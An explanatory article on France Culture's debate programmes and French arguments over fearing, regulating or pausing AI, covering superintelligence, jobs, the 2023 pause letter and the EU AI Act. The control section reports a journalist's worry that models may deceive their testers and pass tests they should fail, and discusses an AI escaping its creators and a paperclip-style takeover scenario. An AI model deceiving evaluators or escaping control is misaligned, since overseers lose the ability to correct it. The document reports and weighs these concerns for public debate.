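# France Culture's "Le Temps du débat" on whether to fear, regulate or pause AI

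## The programme and its episodes on AI

*Le Temps du débat* ("Time for Debate") was a weekday discussion programme on France Culture, the French public radio station for culture, ideas and current affairs. It ran in the early evening from 2019 to 2024 and covered one topical subject per edition. In autumn 2024 the station replaced it with *Questions du soir* ("Evening Questions"), whose first part, *le débat*, kept the same slot. The change came during a busy period of public debate about artificial intelligence (AI), after an open letter called for a pause in AI development in March 2023 and before Paris hosted an international AI summit in February 2025. The evening debates from those years therefore appeared under two programme names and had two presenters.

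France Culture belongs to Radio France, the national public radio company, and broadcasts across the country on FM and online. Its daily audience grew from about 1.5 million in the 2018–19 season to nearly two million in 2023–24. By then it was also the second most podcasted radio station in France, so many people pick a debate by its title from a list instead of hearing it when it airs.

### How the debate works

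In its brochure for the 2019 season, France Culture (2019) scheduled the new programme from 18:20 to 19:00, Monday to Friday. It replaced *Du grain à moudre*, the debate programme that Hervé Gardette had hosted for almost ten years. Under the question "Qu'est-ce qui se passe (vraiment) ?" ("What is (really) going on?"), the station promised a daily debate of ideas at some distance from the noise of the news. It wanted guests mainly from "the world of ideas", along with people who had practical experience of the subject, and said it would choose them with pluralism and the general interest in mind. For debates on AI, that preference favours researchers and philosophers over ministers, though a working engineer or a company founder would also fit.

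Emmanuel Laurentin presented the programme as its *producteur*, the French radio term for someone who usually both devises a programme and hosts it. He studied medieval history at Poitiers and journalism in Lille, according to the Collège de France's profile *Emmanuel Laurentin*, and in 1999 created the history programme that he ran for the next twenty years. He came to the evening debate as a journalist and historian who did not specialise in technology.

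None of the station's season brochures specifies a number of guests, but two seems to be common. The podcast listing for France Culture's *Questions du soir* shows two guests for the 23 May 2025 debate on France and Germany: the head of the Germany programme at the Institut Montaigne, a think tank, and a researcher on Franco-German relations. The recording lasts 37 minutes and 16 seconds. Split evenly, that gives each guest under nineteen minutes, or about twelve with a third guest, without counting the presenter's speaking time. A guest can state a position in that time and answer one or two objections, but there is little room for technical evidence, which matters when the subject is how an AI system behaves or how it will affect employment.

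### The question in the title

Editions usually have a question as their title, and the wording takes part of the answer for granted. The May 2025 debate asked "Le couple franco-allemand est-il encore le moteur de l'Europe ?" ("Is the Franco-German couple still the engine of Europe?"), where "still" implied that the two countries had once driven Europe. An edition of 8 September 2022, which a guest listed on a media page at Princeton University, asked why members of parliament felt in danger from the Conseil national de la refondation, a consultative body that President Macron had just set up. That wording presented the feeling as a fact for the guests to explain.

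The wording of a title can shape a debate on AI, as two invented examples show. "Should we be afraid of AI?" would put a guest worried about unemployment on the same side as one worried about human extinction, although they may agree on almost nothing else. If the title were "How should we regulate AI?", a guest who opposes new rules would have to begin by disputing it. A guest's yes or no is hard to interpret without the exact question, and a loose translation can omit a word that affected the answer.

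### From *Le Temps du débat* to *Questions du soir*

Laurentin was still in charge in the first half of 2023. France Culture (2023) lists him as the programme's producer since 2019 in a biographical note in its summer press kit. The station's schedule for the 2023–24 season (France Culture, 2023) kept *Le Temps du débat* at 18:20, between the evening news and an arts programme.

A year later, the name *Le Temps du débat* was no longer on the schedule. France Culture (2024) announced *Questions du soir* as a new programme for 2024–25, running from 18:00 to 19:30 and presented by Quentin Lafay, who had hosted the station's Saturday morning show the season before. The debate followed the news at 18:20, and a critical discussion of a single idea or concept began at 19:00. The brochure has no exact date for the first edition. France Culture (2025) kept Lafay and the 18:20 debate for 2025–26.

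Evening debates broadcast from January 2023 to the summer of 2024 belong to *Le Temps du débat*, and those from autumn 2024 to the end of 2025 belong to *Questions du soir : le débat*. Any discussion of the pause letter in the weeks after it appeared would therefore have been on Laurentin's programme, and any discussion of the Paris summit as it met would have been on Lafay's.

The newer programme's two halves appear in the same podcast list under the same general title, and only a label (*le débat* or *l'idée*) separates them. The *idée* editions listed for May 2025 run for about 25 minutes and have one guest each. An *idée* edition on AI would be a conversation between the presenter and one thinker, with no other guest to disagree.

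### What survives of a debate on AI

France Culture's brochures present whole programmes and name no evening debate on AI. The podcast listings from May 2025 cover Franco-German relations, the debt that France imposed on Haiti and the image of the desert. Together, these records do not confirm the title, date and guests of any AI episode of either programme. This gap does not show that the programme avoided the subject, but it means nobody can safely use these records to credit a particular argument about AI to one of its guests.

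A podcast listing for one edition would be of limited help. The May 2025 entries give the title, date, running time, production credits, guests and their posts, and a summary of a sentence or two, but no transcript. Such an entry shows who took part and how the station described them. The summary is the station's description of the subject, so it is poor evidence of what any guest thinks. The entries list both Lafay and Stéphanie Villeneuve under "par" ("by") without specifying their roles.

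Podcast directories add little. The entry *Le Débat (Questions du soir)* in Pod Engine, a commercial directory, gives a total of 581 episodes in the programme's feed and shows the newest three, all from July 2026. It dates the first episode to August 2006, many years before either programme existed, so such directories are not a reliable source for dates.

Radio France publishes a monthly list of guests, the *Baromètre du pluralisme*. The January 2026 issue covers 1,757 different people on three stations. Each row has the guest's name and category (academic, journalist, politician, ordinary citizen and so on), the station and programme, the date, and one or more themes. According to a note, AI generates the table and a human checks it. The themes come from a standard news classification and are very broad. "Science and technology" covers both the physicist Alain Aspect on a science programme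 and reviewers on *Le Masque et la Plume*, an arts programme on the sister station France Inter, so a search by theme would bring up far more than AI. A list for the right month could still confirm that a known guest appeared on a known evening, but the January 2026 issue is too late for any debate from 2023 to 2025.

Only the recording, or a transcript of it, can show what a guest argued on air. Guests on programmes like this one have often written books and given interviews on the same subject, but these cannot replace the recording, because people change their emphasis in front of an opponent and sometimes concede points they would never concede in print.

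### General AI and superintelligence

Arguments about the future of AI often use the terms *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) and *superintelligence*. AGI means AI that can do most of the intellectual tasks people can do. French speakers often call it *IA générale* or *IA forte* ("strong AI"). Superintelligence means AI that surpasses the best humans in nearly every intellectual field.

French usage often treats artificial general intelligence and superintelligence as the same thing. A 2025 essay in the online review La Vie des idées describes the American inventor Ray Kurzweil's "technological singularity" as the coming of an artificial superintelligence, and adds "or artificial general intelligence" in brackets. In April's *À quand un Nobel pour une Intelligence artificielle ?*, a 2018 public discussion, a speaker uses *IA forte* and *IA générale* for superintelligence as defined above.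 The speaker is referring to the danger that the physicist Stephen Hawking had warned of, an AI that redesigns itself faster and faster until humans can no longer compete.

France Culture has met the same difficulty. Sorbonne University's *Professors interviewed in a France Culture podcast* (2025), a notice from the week before the Paris summit, describes general AI as AI "that could surpass humans", then raises the question of whether there is a common definition. (The notice doesn't name the programme, so the discussion cannot count as an edition of "Le Temps du débat".) The definition matters because a guest may expect machines to match most human intellectual work within a few years but doubt that they will surpass everyone. That guest has reason to worry about employment, but less reason to worry about losing control of a superior intelligence.

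## Should AI be feared? Superintelligence and work

Fears about AI include the worry that machines will surpass humans and escape their control, and the separate worry that they will take people's jobs. France Culture has broadcast on both subjects, but no known edition of *Le Temps du débat* or *Questions du soir : le débat* deals with either. French researchers, journalists and essayists have debated the same questions in print and on other programmes, and events in 2026 tested some of their predictions.

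### France Culture's broadcasts on danger and jobs

Antonio Casilli, a sociologist at the Institut Polytechnique de Paris who studies digital labour, has appeared on *Le Temps du débat* twice, according to his website. The first appearance was in a Labour Day edition about the workers and customers of digital platforms, presented by François Saltiel on 1 May 2021. In the second, on 9 February 2022, he discussed rapid-delivery companies with Philippe Moati and Laetitia Dablanc. Neither edition was about AI, and the views on AI attributed to him here come from a 2023 podcast and a 2024 article.

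"From Weak AI to Strong AI: Paranoia", a France Culture discussion that Sorbonne University announced in February 2025, came closer to the subject. It is unclear which programme it was part of. The guests were Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a computer scientist at the university; Giada Pistilli, a philosopher and ethicist at the AI company Hugging Face; and Axel Cypel, an engineer who writes about AI. They were to discuss whether strong AI was scientifically plausible and whether fears about it had any basis. The university's announcement included these questions but not the guests' answers.

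Another France Culture programme, *Le Pourquoi du comment : économie et social*, covered jobs on 28 April 2023, in an episode whose title was a question about why ChatGPT would not replace humans wholesale. Olivier's worksheet for economics pupils, *Pourquoi ChatGPT n'entraînera-t-il pas le grand remplacement des humains ?*, is based on the episode but is less one-sided. Pupils have to explain why ChatGPT might eventually threaten some jobs, and then say which occupations seem safe.

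### Can anyone build a superintelligence?

The argument that superintelligence is dangerous has four premises: people can build such systems, they may do so soon, they may be unable to control them, and the resulting harm could be irreversible. There would be no danger if such systems were impossible to build, but a longer timeline would only postpone it.

Yann LeCun, the French researcher who formerly led AI research at Meta, doubts the first premise for current technology. Zoom Tech's *La super-intelligence est-elle déjà parmi nous ?*, a podcast episode from November 2026, covers his objections. LeCun points out that today's systems cannot do some physical and practical things a child learns naturally. He thinks large language models, the technology behind chatbots, will never be enough for general intelligence. He favours "world models", which would learn how their surroundings behave,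 anticipate the results of their actions and plan from experience. His objection is to one method, and the first premise would be true if his own approach worked.

A related argument in the February 2025 broadcast was that a strong AI able to do everything a human does would need a robot body, because it would have to open a door or pick up a glass of water. Laure Soulier, a lecturer at Sorbonne University, and her doctoral student Salim Aissi explained how they had combined a language model with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. The need for a body follows from defining strong AI as able to do everything humans can. A system confined to computers would not meet that definition, but it could still write software, design molecules or persuade people, which is all that most accounts of the danger require.

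A more philosophical doubt concerns the word "intelligence". The philosopher Daniel Andler discussed it with the musician Joëlle Léandre on *La Suite dans les idées*, another France Culture programme. The programme's introduction, which the music research institute Ircam reproduced, suggests that AI may be to intelligence what a *chien-assis* (a kind of dormer window, literally a "sitting dog") is to a dog. The essay in La Vie des idées contains a similar complaint about describing machines with words traditionally used for people, such as "learning" and "agency". These doubts count more against the claim that machines think or understand than against the argument about superintelligence, which depends on what a machine can do.

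On that point, the sceptics' position became harder to defend in 2026. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open for more than 160 years. Two days later Elon Musk wrote that the world had entered the singularity. In September OpenAI had published a computer-checked solution to another famous problem, on the equations of fluid flow, which about 10,000 AI agents found in 88 hours, according to Live Science (September 2026), in *Why would you ruin your career?*. (The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes the credit for the method.)

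Zoom Tech proposes judging progress by a system's level of performance, range of skills and autonomy. The proofs show very high performance in mathematics, and the work of the 10,000 agents also shows considerable autonomy. These results refute the prediction that AI could never solve problems at the highest level, but they don't address LeCun's point about range and physical skill, since a proof requires no knowledge of what happens when someone drops a glass.

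### How soon?

Predictions of when AI will surpass humans have a mixed record. According to Sorbonne University's notice, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, thought general AI might arrive in 2025. The notice defines general AI as AI that surpasses humans, and by that definition it did not arrive. Laurent Alexandre, a doctor and essayist, expects AI to exceed the intelligence of almost all humans in 2027, which is still a year away. In the podcast interview *Les politiques sont perdus face à l'IA*, he points to progress in mathematics, where AI overtook researchers who had thought high-level problems were beyond its reach.

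Alexandre's supporting claim that AI's tendency to make things up is disappearing holds only for some models. Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, measures how often a model guesses when it fails to answer a factual question correctly. The firm reported a rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra a month later in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*.

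In *IA, quo vadis ?* (2026), written for a book on emerging technologies, Daniel Andler and Mehdi Khamassi compare AI's arrival in public awareness to a sudden summer storm, although decades of theory and engineering led up to it. People who first noticed AI with ChatGPT in late 2022 may therefore have mistaken when they discovered it for when its progress began.

A better reason to expect superintelligence soon is that AI might speed up its own development. Stephen Hawking had warned of this, and Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, said after the Riemann proof that AI could soon automate much of scientific research, including research on AI. Company figures from 2026 give Wang's prediction some support:

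- Anthropic, in a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision. The figure for February was under 1%. The estimate relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models.
- OpenAI (November 2026), in *Research acceleration*, estimated that in October its agents completed unaided 46% of the research tasks handed to them that would take a person two to four hours. In March they had completed 23%.
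- Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt (October 2026), in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, nevertheless called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains, as The News International (November 2026) reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

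AI is taking over a growing part of AI research, but it is less clear whether this makes the research go faster and faster, as Hawking feared. A laboratory can automate many tasks and still have to wait for computing power or for the people who direct and check the work.

### Control and irreversible harm

Frédéric Filloux, a journalist who spent several months investigating AI models, accepts the third premise. In the interview *L'IA peut-elle échapper à ses créateurs ?*, first broadcast on 25 February 2026, he says that a newly trained model is completely uncontrolled and may give out dangerous information or behave unexpectedly. Engineers cannot simply program it not to, so they train it on thousands of example questions and answers they have written, then repeatedly look for bad behaviour and correct it. Filloux compares this process, known as *alignment*, to pruning a rose bush.

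Filloux worries because AI developers see only the behaviour that their tests bring out, whereas a gardener can see the whole plant that has grown before cutting it. Deception concerns him most, because some models give users the answers they expect, and a model that did the same with its testers would pass tests it ought to fail. He also thinks people understand less of how models work internally as the models become more powerful. If he is right, the third premise becomes more plausible as the first two come true.

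Laurence Devillers, a professor of AI at Sorbonne University, warns that without safeguards "we are heading for major risks", which makes the danger depend partly on what people do about it. Her warning is the title of *« Sans garde-fous, on va vers des risques majeurs »* (Jourdin, 2026), which presents her interview for Public Sénat, the French Senate's television channel. Devillers also took part in the 2018 discussion that April transcribed, whose title question was when an AI would win a Nobel prize. That question sounded less fanciful by December 2026, when the interview appeared.

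For the fourth premise, Hawking's reason was the slowness of human evolution. People usually recover from a bad technology by noticing the damage and changing course, which becomes difficult if the technology is more capable than they are and has reasons to resist. Alexandre likewise speaks of living alongside an intelligent species far superior to humanity. He would forbid AI to improve itself without supervision or to make decisions without human authorisation. (Others propose a pause.)

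*L'IA pourrait-elle vraiment provoquer la disparition de l'humanité ?* (Numerama, 2026), an article from *The Conversation*, weighs five scenarios for the end of humanity. In one, a very powerful AI pursues its goal regardless of human survival and turns the planet into paperclip factories. Others include AI helping someone make biological weapons or contributing to a nuclear war. The paperclip scenario needs all four premises except the one about timing. The biological scenario needs only a capable model and a person who wants to misuse it, and a nuclear war could follow from an ordinary error in a military system. AI could therefore cause irreversible harm in these two ways even if doubts about superintelligence are justified.

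How likely any of this is remains a matter of judgement. In the Radio France newsletter *C'est une IApocalypse !*, Becker (2026) asked whether to fear faster AI development and mentioned Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic. According to the Center for AI Safety (September 2026), in *AISN #81*, Hubinger had put the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10% while judging current models low-risk. His figure is not based on a calculation that outsiders could check.

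### Is it marketing, and is it a distraction?

Some critics think the argument persists because it is useful to technology companies. *Pourquoi l'IA ne va pas tous nous tuer d'ici 10 ans* (2026), an article in NVO, the magazine of the CGT trade union, says researchers have repeatedly refuted the belief that AI will cause human extinction. It argues that this belief lets the technology giants steer democratic debate and influence the rules that will apply to them. The essay in La Vie des idées makes a similar claim about transhumanism, the movement that hopes to transcend human limits through technology, describing it as Silicon Valley's main ideology and as serving its industries.

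This view has some merit. A speaker at the 2018 discussion listed well-known people who shared Hawking's fear, including Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind, all of whom had run or helped run technology companies. Becker adds that the industry has called for regulation for years with no concrete result. If such calls rarely lead to anything, a company risks little by making them.

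But Hawking had no AI product to sell, and Filloux and Devillers are a journalist and an academic. The 2018 discussion also took place more than four years before ChatGPT, so the fear cannot have begun as an advertisement for chatbots. A company's motives may explain why its executives talk about extinction and why newspapers print it, but they are not evidence of whether people could control a future system. NVO also overstates what researchers can prove. They can show that a current model lacks some ability, but they cannot refute a forecast about models that nobody has built.

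Casilli objects that the talk draws attention away from people AI already harms. In *Intelligence artificielle* (2024), he points to the low-paid "micro-workers" who do small online tasks to train algorithms, including for OpenAI. He considers their situation a far more real risk than "science-fiction scenarios" in which robots take over human work. The Numerama article similarly suggests that the most credible danger may lie in AI's effects on society, such as unemployment, disinformation and division.

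Defenders of the argument can reply that a less likely harm may still deserve attention if it would be permanent and affect everyone. Some measures would also serve both causes. Filloux wants academics and others with no commercial interest to be able to examine the models, and they could also investigate how micro-workers are treated. However, airtime is limited, and spending twenty minutes on extinction leaves little time to discuss the people who label data.

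### Which tasks AI takes over

Economists usually discuss AI and jobs in terms of two opposing effects. Céline Antonin, an economist at the research centre OFCE, described them at a seminar on 2 February 2024, whose published record is OFCE's *L'intelligence artificielle* (2024). The *displacement effect* (*effet d'éviction*) is the loss of work when AI takes over tasks that people used to do. The *productivity effect* is the hiring that follows when AI frees time for creative work, employees produce more, and the company becomes more competitive and gains market share. But a company that gains market share takes customers from its competitors, who may then dismiss staff. For total employment to rise, people must buy more of the product altogether, or spend what they save on something else.

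Antonin cited evidence that AI affects office work first. The International Labour Organization (ILO) found that AI could replace clerical workers but would mostly help managers by freeing their time. Across all occupations, the ILO saw more potential for AI to help workers than to replace them. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues estimated that about 20% of workers could see at least half of their tasks affected by language models. Affected tasks include those that would take half as long but still be done by the same person.

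Casilli dismisses the article by Eloundou's group, which included OpenAI researchers, as a marketing tool designed largely to attract media attention to the company. He expects employers to give employees more tasks while holding down real wages, as he thinks they have done with earlier machines. In the ILO podcast *Scared of ChatGPT?* (Casilli, 2023), he had called for a proper study of the effects on the labour market that would include the low-paid workers behind AI as well as policymakers.

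At the OFCE seminar, Gilles Babinet, then co-president of the Conseil national du numérique, a government advisory body on digital matters, warned against judging too early. He said the internal combustion engine took fifty years to spread through society. Babinet also noted that studies contradicted one another. Some found that the least productive workers gained most from AI, while according to others it would affect highly qualified people, such as specialised lawyers, well before delivery workers. He added that measurements of current tools would not hold for the next ones. Antonin replied that productivity gains from AI were appearing unusually fast, though she agreed that companies often become less productive while their staff learn a new technology.

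### An example: the call-centre agent

Customer support is a good occupation for comparing the two effects, because it has both an early experiment and later employment figures. One of the studies Antonin cited, by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, followed support staff who advised small businesses on software. An AI assistant made them 14% more productive and narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger employees.

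Suppose a call centre receives 2,000 queries a day and each agent handles 20, so it needs 100 agents. With a 14% productivity gain, each agent handles 22.8 queries, and the centre needs only about 88 agents for the same work, which is the displacement effect. If faster service attracts 14% more queries, the centre needs 100 agents again, and the productivity effect cancels the displacement effect.

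The result changes once the software answers some customers on its own. If V is the number of queries, *a* the share that AI handles alone and *p* the number that each agent can handle, the centre needs (1 − *a*) × V / *p* agents. If *a* is 30%, it needs about 61 agents. To keep all 100, it would need 63% more queries, which is hard to imagine for most companies. The software would probably take the easy queries, leaving agents with ones that take longer, so somewhat fewer jobs would be lost than this calculation suggests. The 14% came from an assistant that worked alongside an employee, and such experiments are of little use for predicting what happens when the AI answers the customer directly.

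The later figures point to displacement, though on a modest scale so far. Revelio Labs (October 2026) reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that worldwide call-centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The fall began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots. The timing suggests a link, but companies also cut call-centre staff for other reasons, including weak demand. The Straits Times (November 2026) reported in *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* that contact-centre and business-process companies in the Philippines added about 60,000 workers in 2025.

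These figures support the ILO's expectation that clerical work would be among the first to disappear. They count against a strong version of the claim that AI moves work around without replacing jobs, which Berthier's 2024 interview makes in its title, *Les IA déplacent le travail mais ne remplacent pas des emplois*. They also suggest that the wholesale replacement of call-centre staff will be slow, if it happens at all.

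### Who bears the loss?

At the OFCE seminar, the economist Mireille Elbaum asked who would bear the costs of adjustment and how companies would share the gains with their staff. Revelio Labs found that in the middle-income countries it studied, half of the call-centre workers who left found other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay. Those who took lower pay bore part of the cost of adjustment, but they do not appear in unemployment figures because they have jobs. This fits Casilli's prediction that AI would do more to make jobs precarious than to destroy them.

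Across the wider economy, Goldman Sachs has counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month (*Goldman crunches the layoff math*, Fortune, December 2026). The count relies on companies' own explanations, and a company may prefer to credit AI for cuts it would have made anyway. It also leaves out people whom companies never hired because software did the work. US hiring had stalled by November 2026, although unemployment was only 4.0% (*November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*, HRD America, December 2026).

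Goldman also estimated that employment in construction connected with data centres was 319,000 jobs above trend. That is more than the number of layoffs, but it would be wrong to subtract one from the other. Goldman sees AI holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry, and few laid-off designers will become electricians. Much of the construction work will also end when the buildings are finished.

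These figures don't show whether the productivity effect will eventually outweigh displacement. The speaker in Berthier's interview thinks that AI changes work much as steam engines, computers and robots did, and that predictions of the end of work are as old as the first factory machines. After earlier waves of automation, people found other work that machines could not do. Alexandre expects AI to disrupt every occupation, including the most sophisticated. If AI surpassed people at nearly all of them, there would be little or no such work left to find. The fears about superintelligence and work are therefore linked, because the comparison with earlier machines is reassuring only as long as superintelligence stays out of reach.

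In France, who pays has become an issue in the campaign for the 2027 presidential election. RTL's *EN DIRECT* (2026) covered a debate on AI among five candidates, held in Paris on 4 December 2026. Édouard Philippe wanted to reorganise the civil service, while Raphaël Glucksmann argued against cutting posts.

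## Should AI be regulated or paused?

*Le Temps du débat* discussed the pause letter on 13 June 2023, in an edition called "L'intelligence artificielle est-elle un nouvel humanisme ?" ("Is artificial intelligence a new humanism?"). The library catalogue of emlyon, a business school in Lyon, lists the edition with Emmanuel Laurentin as presenter. Its summary, which names no guests, opens with the letter and ends with the question of whether AI's economic, artistic and ethical upheaval is a cause for worry. No other AI edition of either evening debate has a title and date on record.

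The broadcast was timely because the European Parliament voted the next day on its version of the AI Act, the European Union's regulation on AI. No known edition covers the Act itself or the Paris summit of February 2025. French arguments on all three subjects appear in essays, newspapers and parliamentary papers, but there is no evidence that the people who made them took part in Laurentin's broadcast that evening.

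### What the letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published the letter in March 2023. *Call for a Pause in Artificial Intelligence Developments* (2023), an explainer from the French campaign group Alliance VITA, describes the institute as a lobbying think tank concerned with large-scale risks from AI, biotechnology, nuclear weapons and climate change.

The signatories wanted all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 about a week before the letter's date. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every important developer. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, governments were to impose it. Developers and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, which outsiders would audit. Existing chatbots would stay online, and most AI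 research would continue.

French accounts often described the request as broader than it was. France Culture's summary refers to suspending "les avancées de l'intelligence artificielle" (advances in AI). In a written question on the website of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, a deputy described a pause in the development of ChatGPT, then asked how the government would protect internet users, especially the youngest. The pause could not have done much to protect them, since teenagers would have kept using the same ChatGPT.

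### Does the danger justify a delay?

The philosopher Gaspard Koenig thought the signatories mainly feared a general AI with a form of consciousness, which would free itself from its creators and eventually destroy all life on Earth. He traced the idea to the writers Nick Bostrom and Max Tegmark. But the argument about superintelligence does not depend on machines being conscious. The letter also raised concerns about propaganda and job losses, which much simpler systems can cause.

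Anne Alombert, in her essay for La Vie des idées, accepts that digital technology has dangers but thinks the letter posed the problem badly. In her view, algorithms are not about to become conscious, but a new industrial revolution is automating mental work as earlier ones automated manual work. If she is right, a halt to training larger models would leave most of the problem unaddressed, because employers can reorganise an office around existing models.

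Others questioned the motives behind the alarm. Pajot (2024), in a study for the French international relations institute Ifri, argued that both the enthusiasm and the dread of 2023 rested partly on stories that readers need to decode. Tronçon (2024) went further in conference slides, presenting the moratorium as a manoeuvre in stages. In his account, companies first frighten the public with an AI that nobody controls, so that nobody is responsible for it. The state then prepares to pay for the damage, and finally leaves AI to the "serious people", a handful of large companies, while funding their basic research.

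Tronçon has a point about who would pay, since the letter called for well-funded institutions to cope with the disruption AI would cause, and taxpayers would presumably fund them. But it also called for legal liability for harm caused by AI, which is the opposite of his first stage. The pause would mainly have restricted the few companies able to train a model larger than GPT-4, although it would also have preserved OpenAI's lead over the rest.

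One can also reject the talk of superintelligence and still want rules. Laurence Devillers, who has warned of major risks without safeguards, dismissed such talk in DirectIndustry e-Magazine's *The Talk About Superintelligence Is Just Big Tech Marketing* (2025).

### Could anyone enforce a halt?

Thierry Berthier argued that the race to general AI would continue with or without a moratorium. According to European Scientist's *ChatGPT un nouvel outil au service de l'algorithmocratie*, he sorted those asking for a pause into four groups: competitors who want time to catch up, people who apply the precautionary principle because they confuse strong AI with AGI, people who want to control all progress, and opponents of growth and progress. Elon Musk fits the first group rather well, since he signed the letter asking for a pause in the same month he set up his own AI company. Yoshua Bengio, an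 academic who also signed, had no product to update and doesn't fit easily into any of the groups.

Berthier's prediction was right. No major laboratory announced a six-month pause, and no government imposed one. In April 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 but was still improving GPT-4, and outsiders could check neither claim. A pause would be hard to verify. Training a very large model takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, so inspectors would know which buildings to visit. They would find it much harder to establish what the chips were computing, or to notice an improvement that needed few chips.

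Koenig mentions Italy's data-protection regulator, which blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023. OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later after making changes. The regulator was concerned about personal data rather than the survival of civilisation. It could act fast because the service was offered to people in Italy, whereas a pause in training would have required the United States and China to cooperate. De Roucy-Rochegonde (2025), also at Ifri, writes that international AI governance is shaped by many actors whose interests often diverge, and that it reflects current geopolitical tensions.

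### Six months, too long and too short

The review *Esprit* published the best-known French essay on the subject in April 2023. Globernance's *Moratoire artificiel* (2023) is sympathetic to slowing down, since discrimination, loss of control, insecure jobs and disinformation all seem to be reasons to gain time, agree on ethical and political criteria, and set up bodies to inspect and certify AI. Yet the essay considers a six-month pause both too long and too short, and suspects that other interests lie behind the request for one.

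Both parts of that judgement are reasonable. Six months is a long time for competing companies to trust one another, and very little time for a public institution to act. The French parliament's science office took on a study of the new AI systems in July 2023, and its report, the Sénat's *ChatGPT, et après ?*, appeared about sixteen months later. The AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to law.

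Engineers can work faster than legislators, especially if they know what to fix. The experts' task in the 2023 letter was much vaguer. They were to write protocols that would make advanced systems safe beyond reasonable doubt.

The essay in Esprit also suggests that it may be riskier to stop improving the models than to continue. A faulty system would remain in use, and patients might wait longer for a useful medical tool. The letter had partly addressed this objection by calling for researchers to spend the pause making existing systems more accurate and safe. The objection is stronger if safety depends on building larger models, for example because researchers can study some dangerous behaviour only once a model is capable of it.

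A pause is worthwhile when Δ*p* × *L* is greater than *C*, where *L* is the loss from a catastrophe, Δ*p* is the amount by which a pause lowers its probability, and *C* is the loss from waiting. Koenig and Alombert doubt that the catastrophe the signatories imagined is likely, which would leave little probability for a pause to remove. Berthier objects that if everyone else keeps going, a pause removes almost none of the danger, so Δ*p* is small however large *L* may be. Someone who accepts that extinction is possible can therefore still oppose a six-month pause.

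### Newer calls for bans

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a much shorter statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Setting conditions instead of an end date deals with the complaint about six months but creates a new difficulty. Inspectors can estimate how much computing a training run uses, but nobody can be sure beforehand whether the result will be a superintelligence.

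French campaigners have tried a narrower approach. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie directs the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a French safety organisation that evaluates models for the EU and leads the Global Call for AI Red Lines, according to *Are We Losing Control?*, AI-Phi's announcement of a talk by him. The campaign, which began in September 2025, asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for. AI development within those limits could continue.

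### How the AI Act classifies systems

The AI Act stops very little. It became law in August 2024 and regulates AI mainly according to its use, at four levels of risk. A company that recruits staff with AI could come across all of them:

- **Unacceptable risk.** Software that infers candidates' emotions from their faces during a video interview is illegal, except for medical or safety reasons. The bans have applied since February 2025.
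- **High risk.** Software that ranks CVs is legal but subject to strict duties, because it can decide who gets a job. Its developer must manage the risks, check the quality of the data, keep technical records and make human supervision possible. The employer must assign someone competent to supervise it and tell candidates about it.
- **Limited risk.** A chatbot that answers questions about the vacancy must make clear that it is a machine, unless this is obvious.
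- **Minimal risk.** The spam filter on the recruiter's email has no particular obligations.

This scheme did not suit general-purpose models, which can both rank CVs and write poems. Legislators therefore added separate duties for developers of these models, in force since August 2025. A developer must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from some of these duties.

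Developers of the most powerful models, which carry "systemic risk", must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate of that total is six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) times the number of tokens (the pieces of text it learned from). A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens comes to 3.6 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold. One with 24 billion parameters and 8 trillion tokens comes to about 1.2 × 10²⁴, so its developer has only the basic duties.

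Most duties for high-risk AI were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules. The change needed approval from the Parliament and the member states, so employers can check the consolidated text of the regulation for the date that applies to them. Also in November 2025, Julien Malaurent, who teaches at ESSEC business school, urged Europe not to give up regulating, in a *Libération* article listed among ESSEC's *Articles ou vidéos de vulgarisation*.

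### Does it protect citizens or handicap companies?

At the end of June 2023, about 150 executives from companies including Siemens, Renault and Airbus signed an open letter against the Parliament's draft. They argued that it would damage Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty without dealing with the real problems. They objected most to the rules for general-purpose models, which they said would impose heavy costs on developers however the models were used. They wanted the law to state broad principles and leave the details to a specialised body. One signatory was Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised Mistral AI, a Paris company that had just raised €105 million, weeks after its creation.

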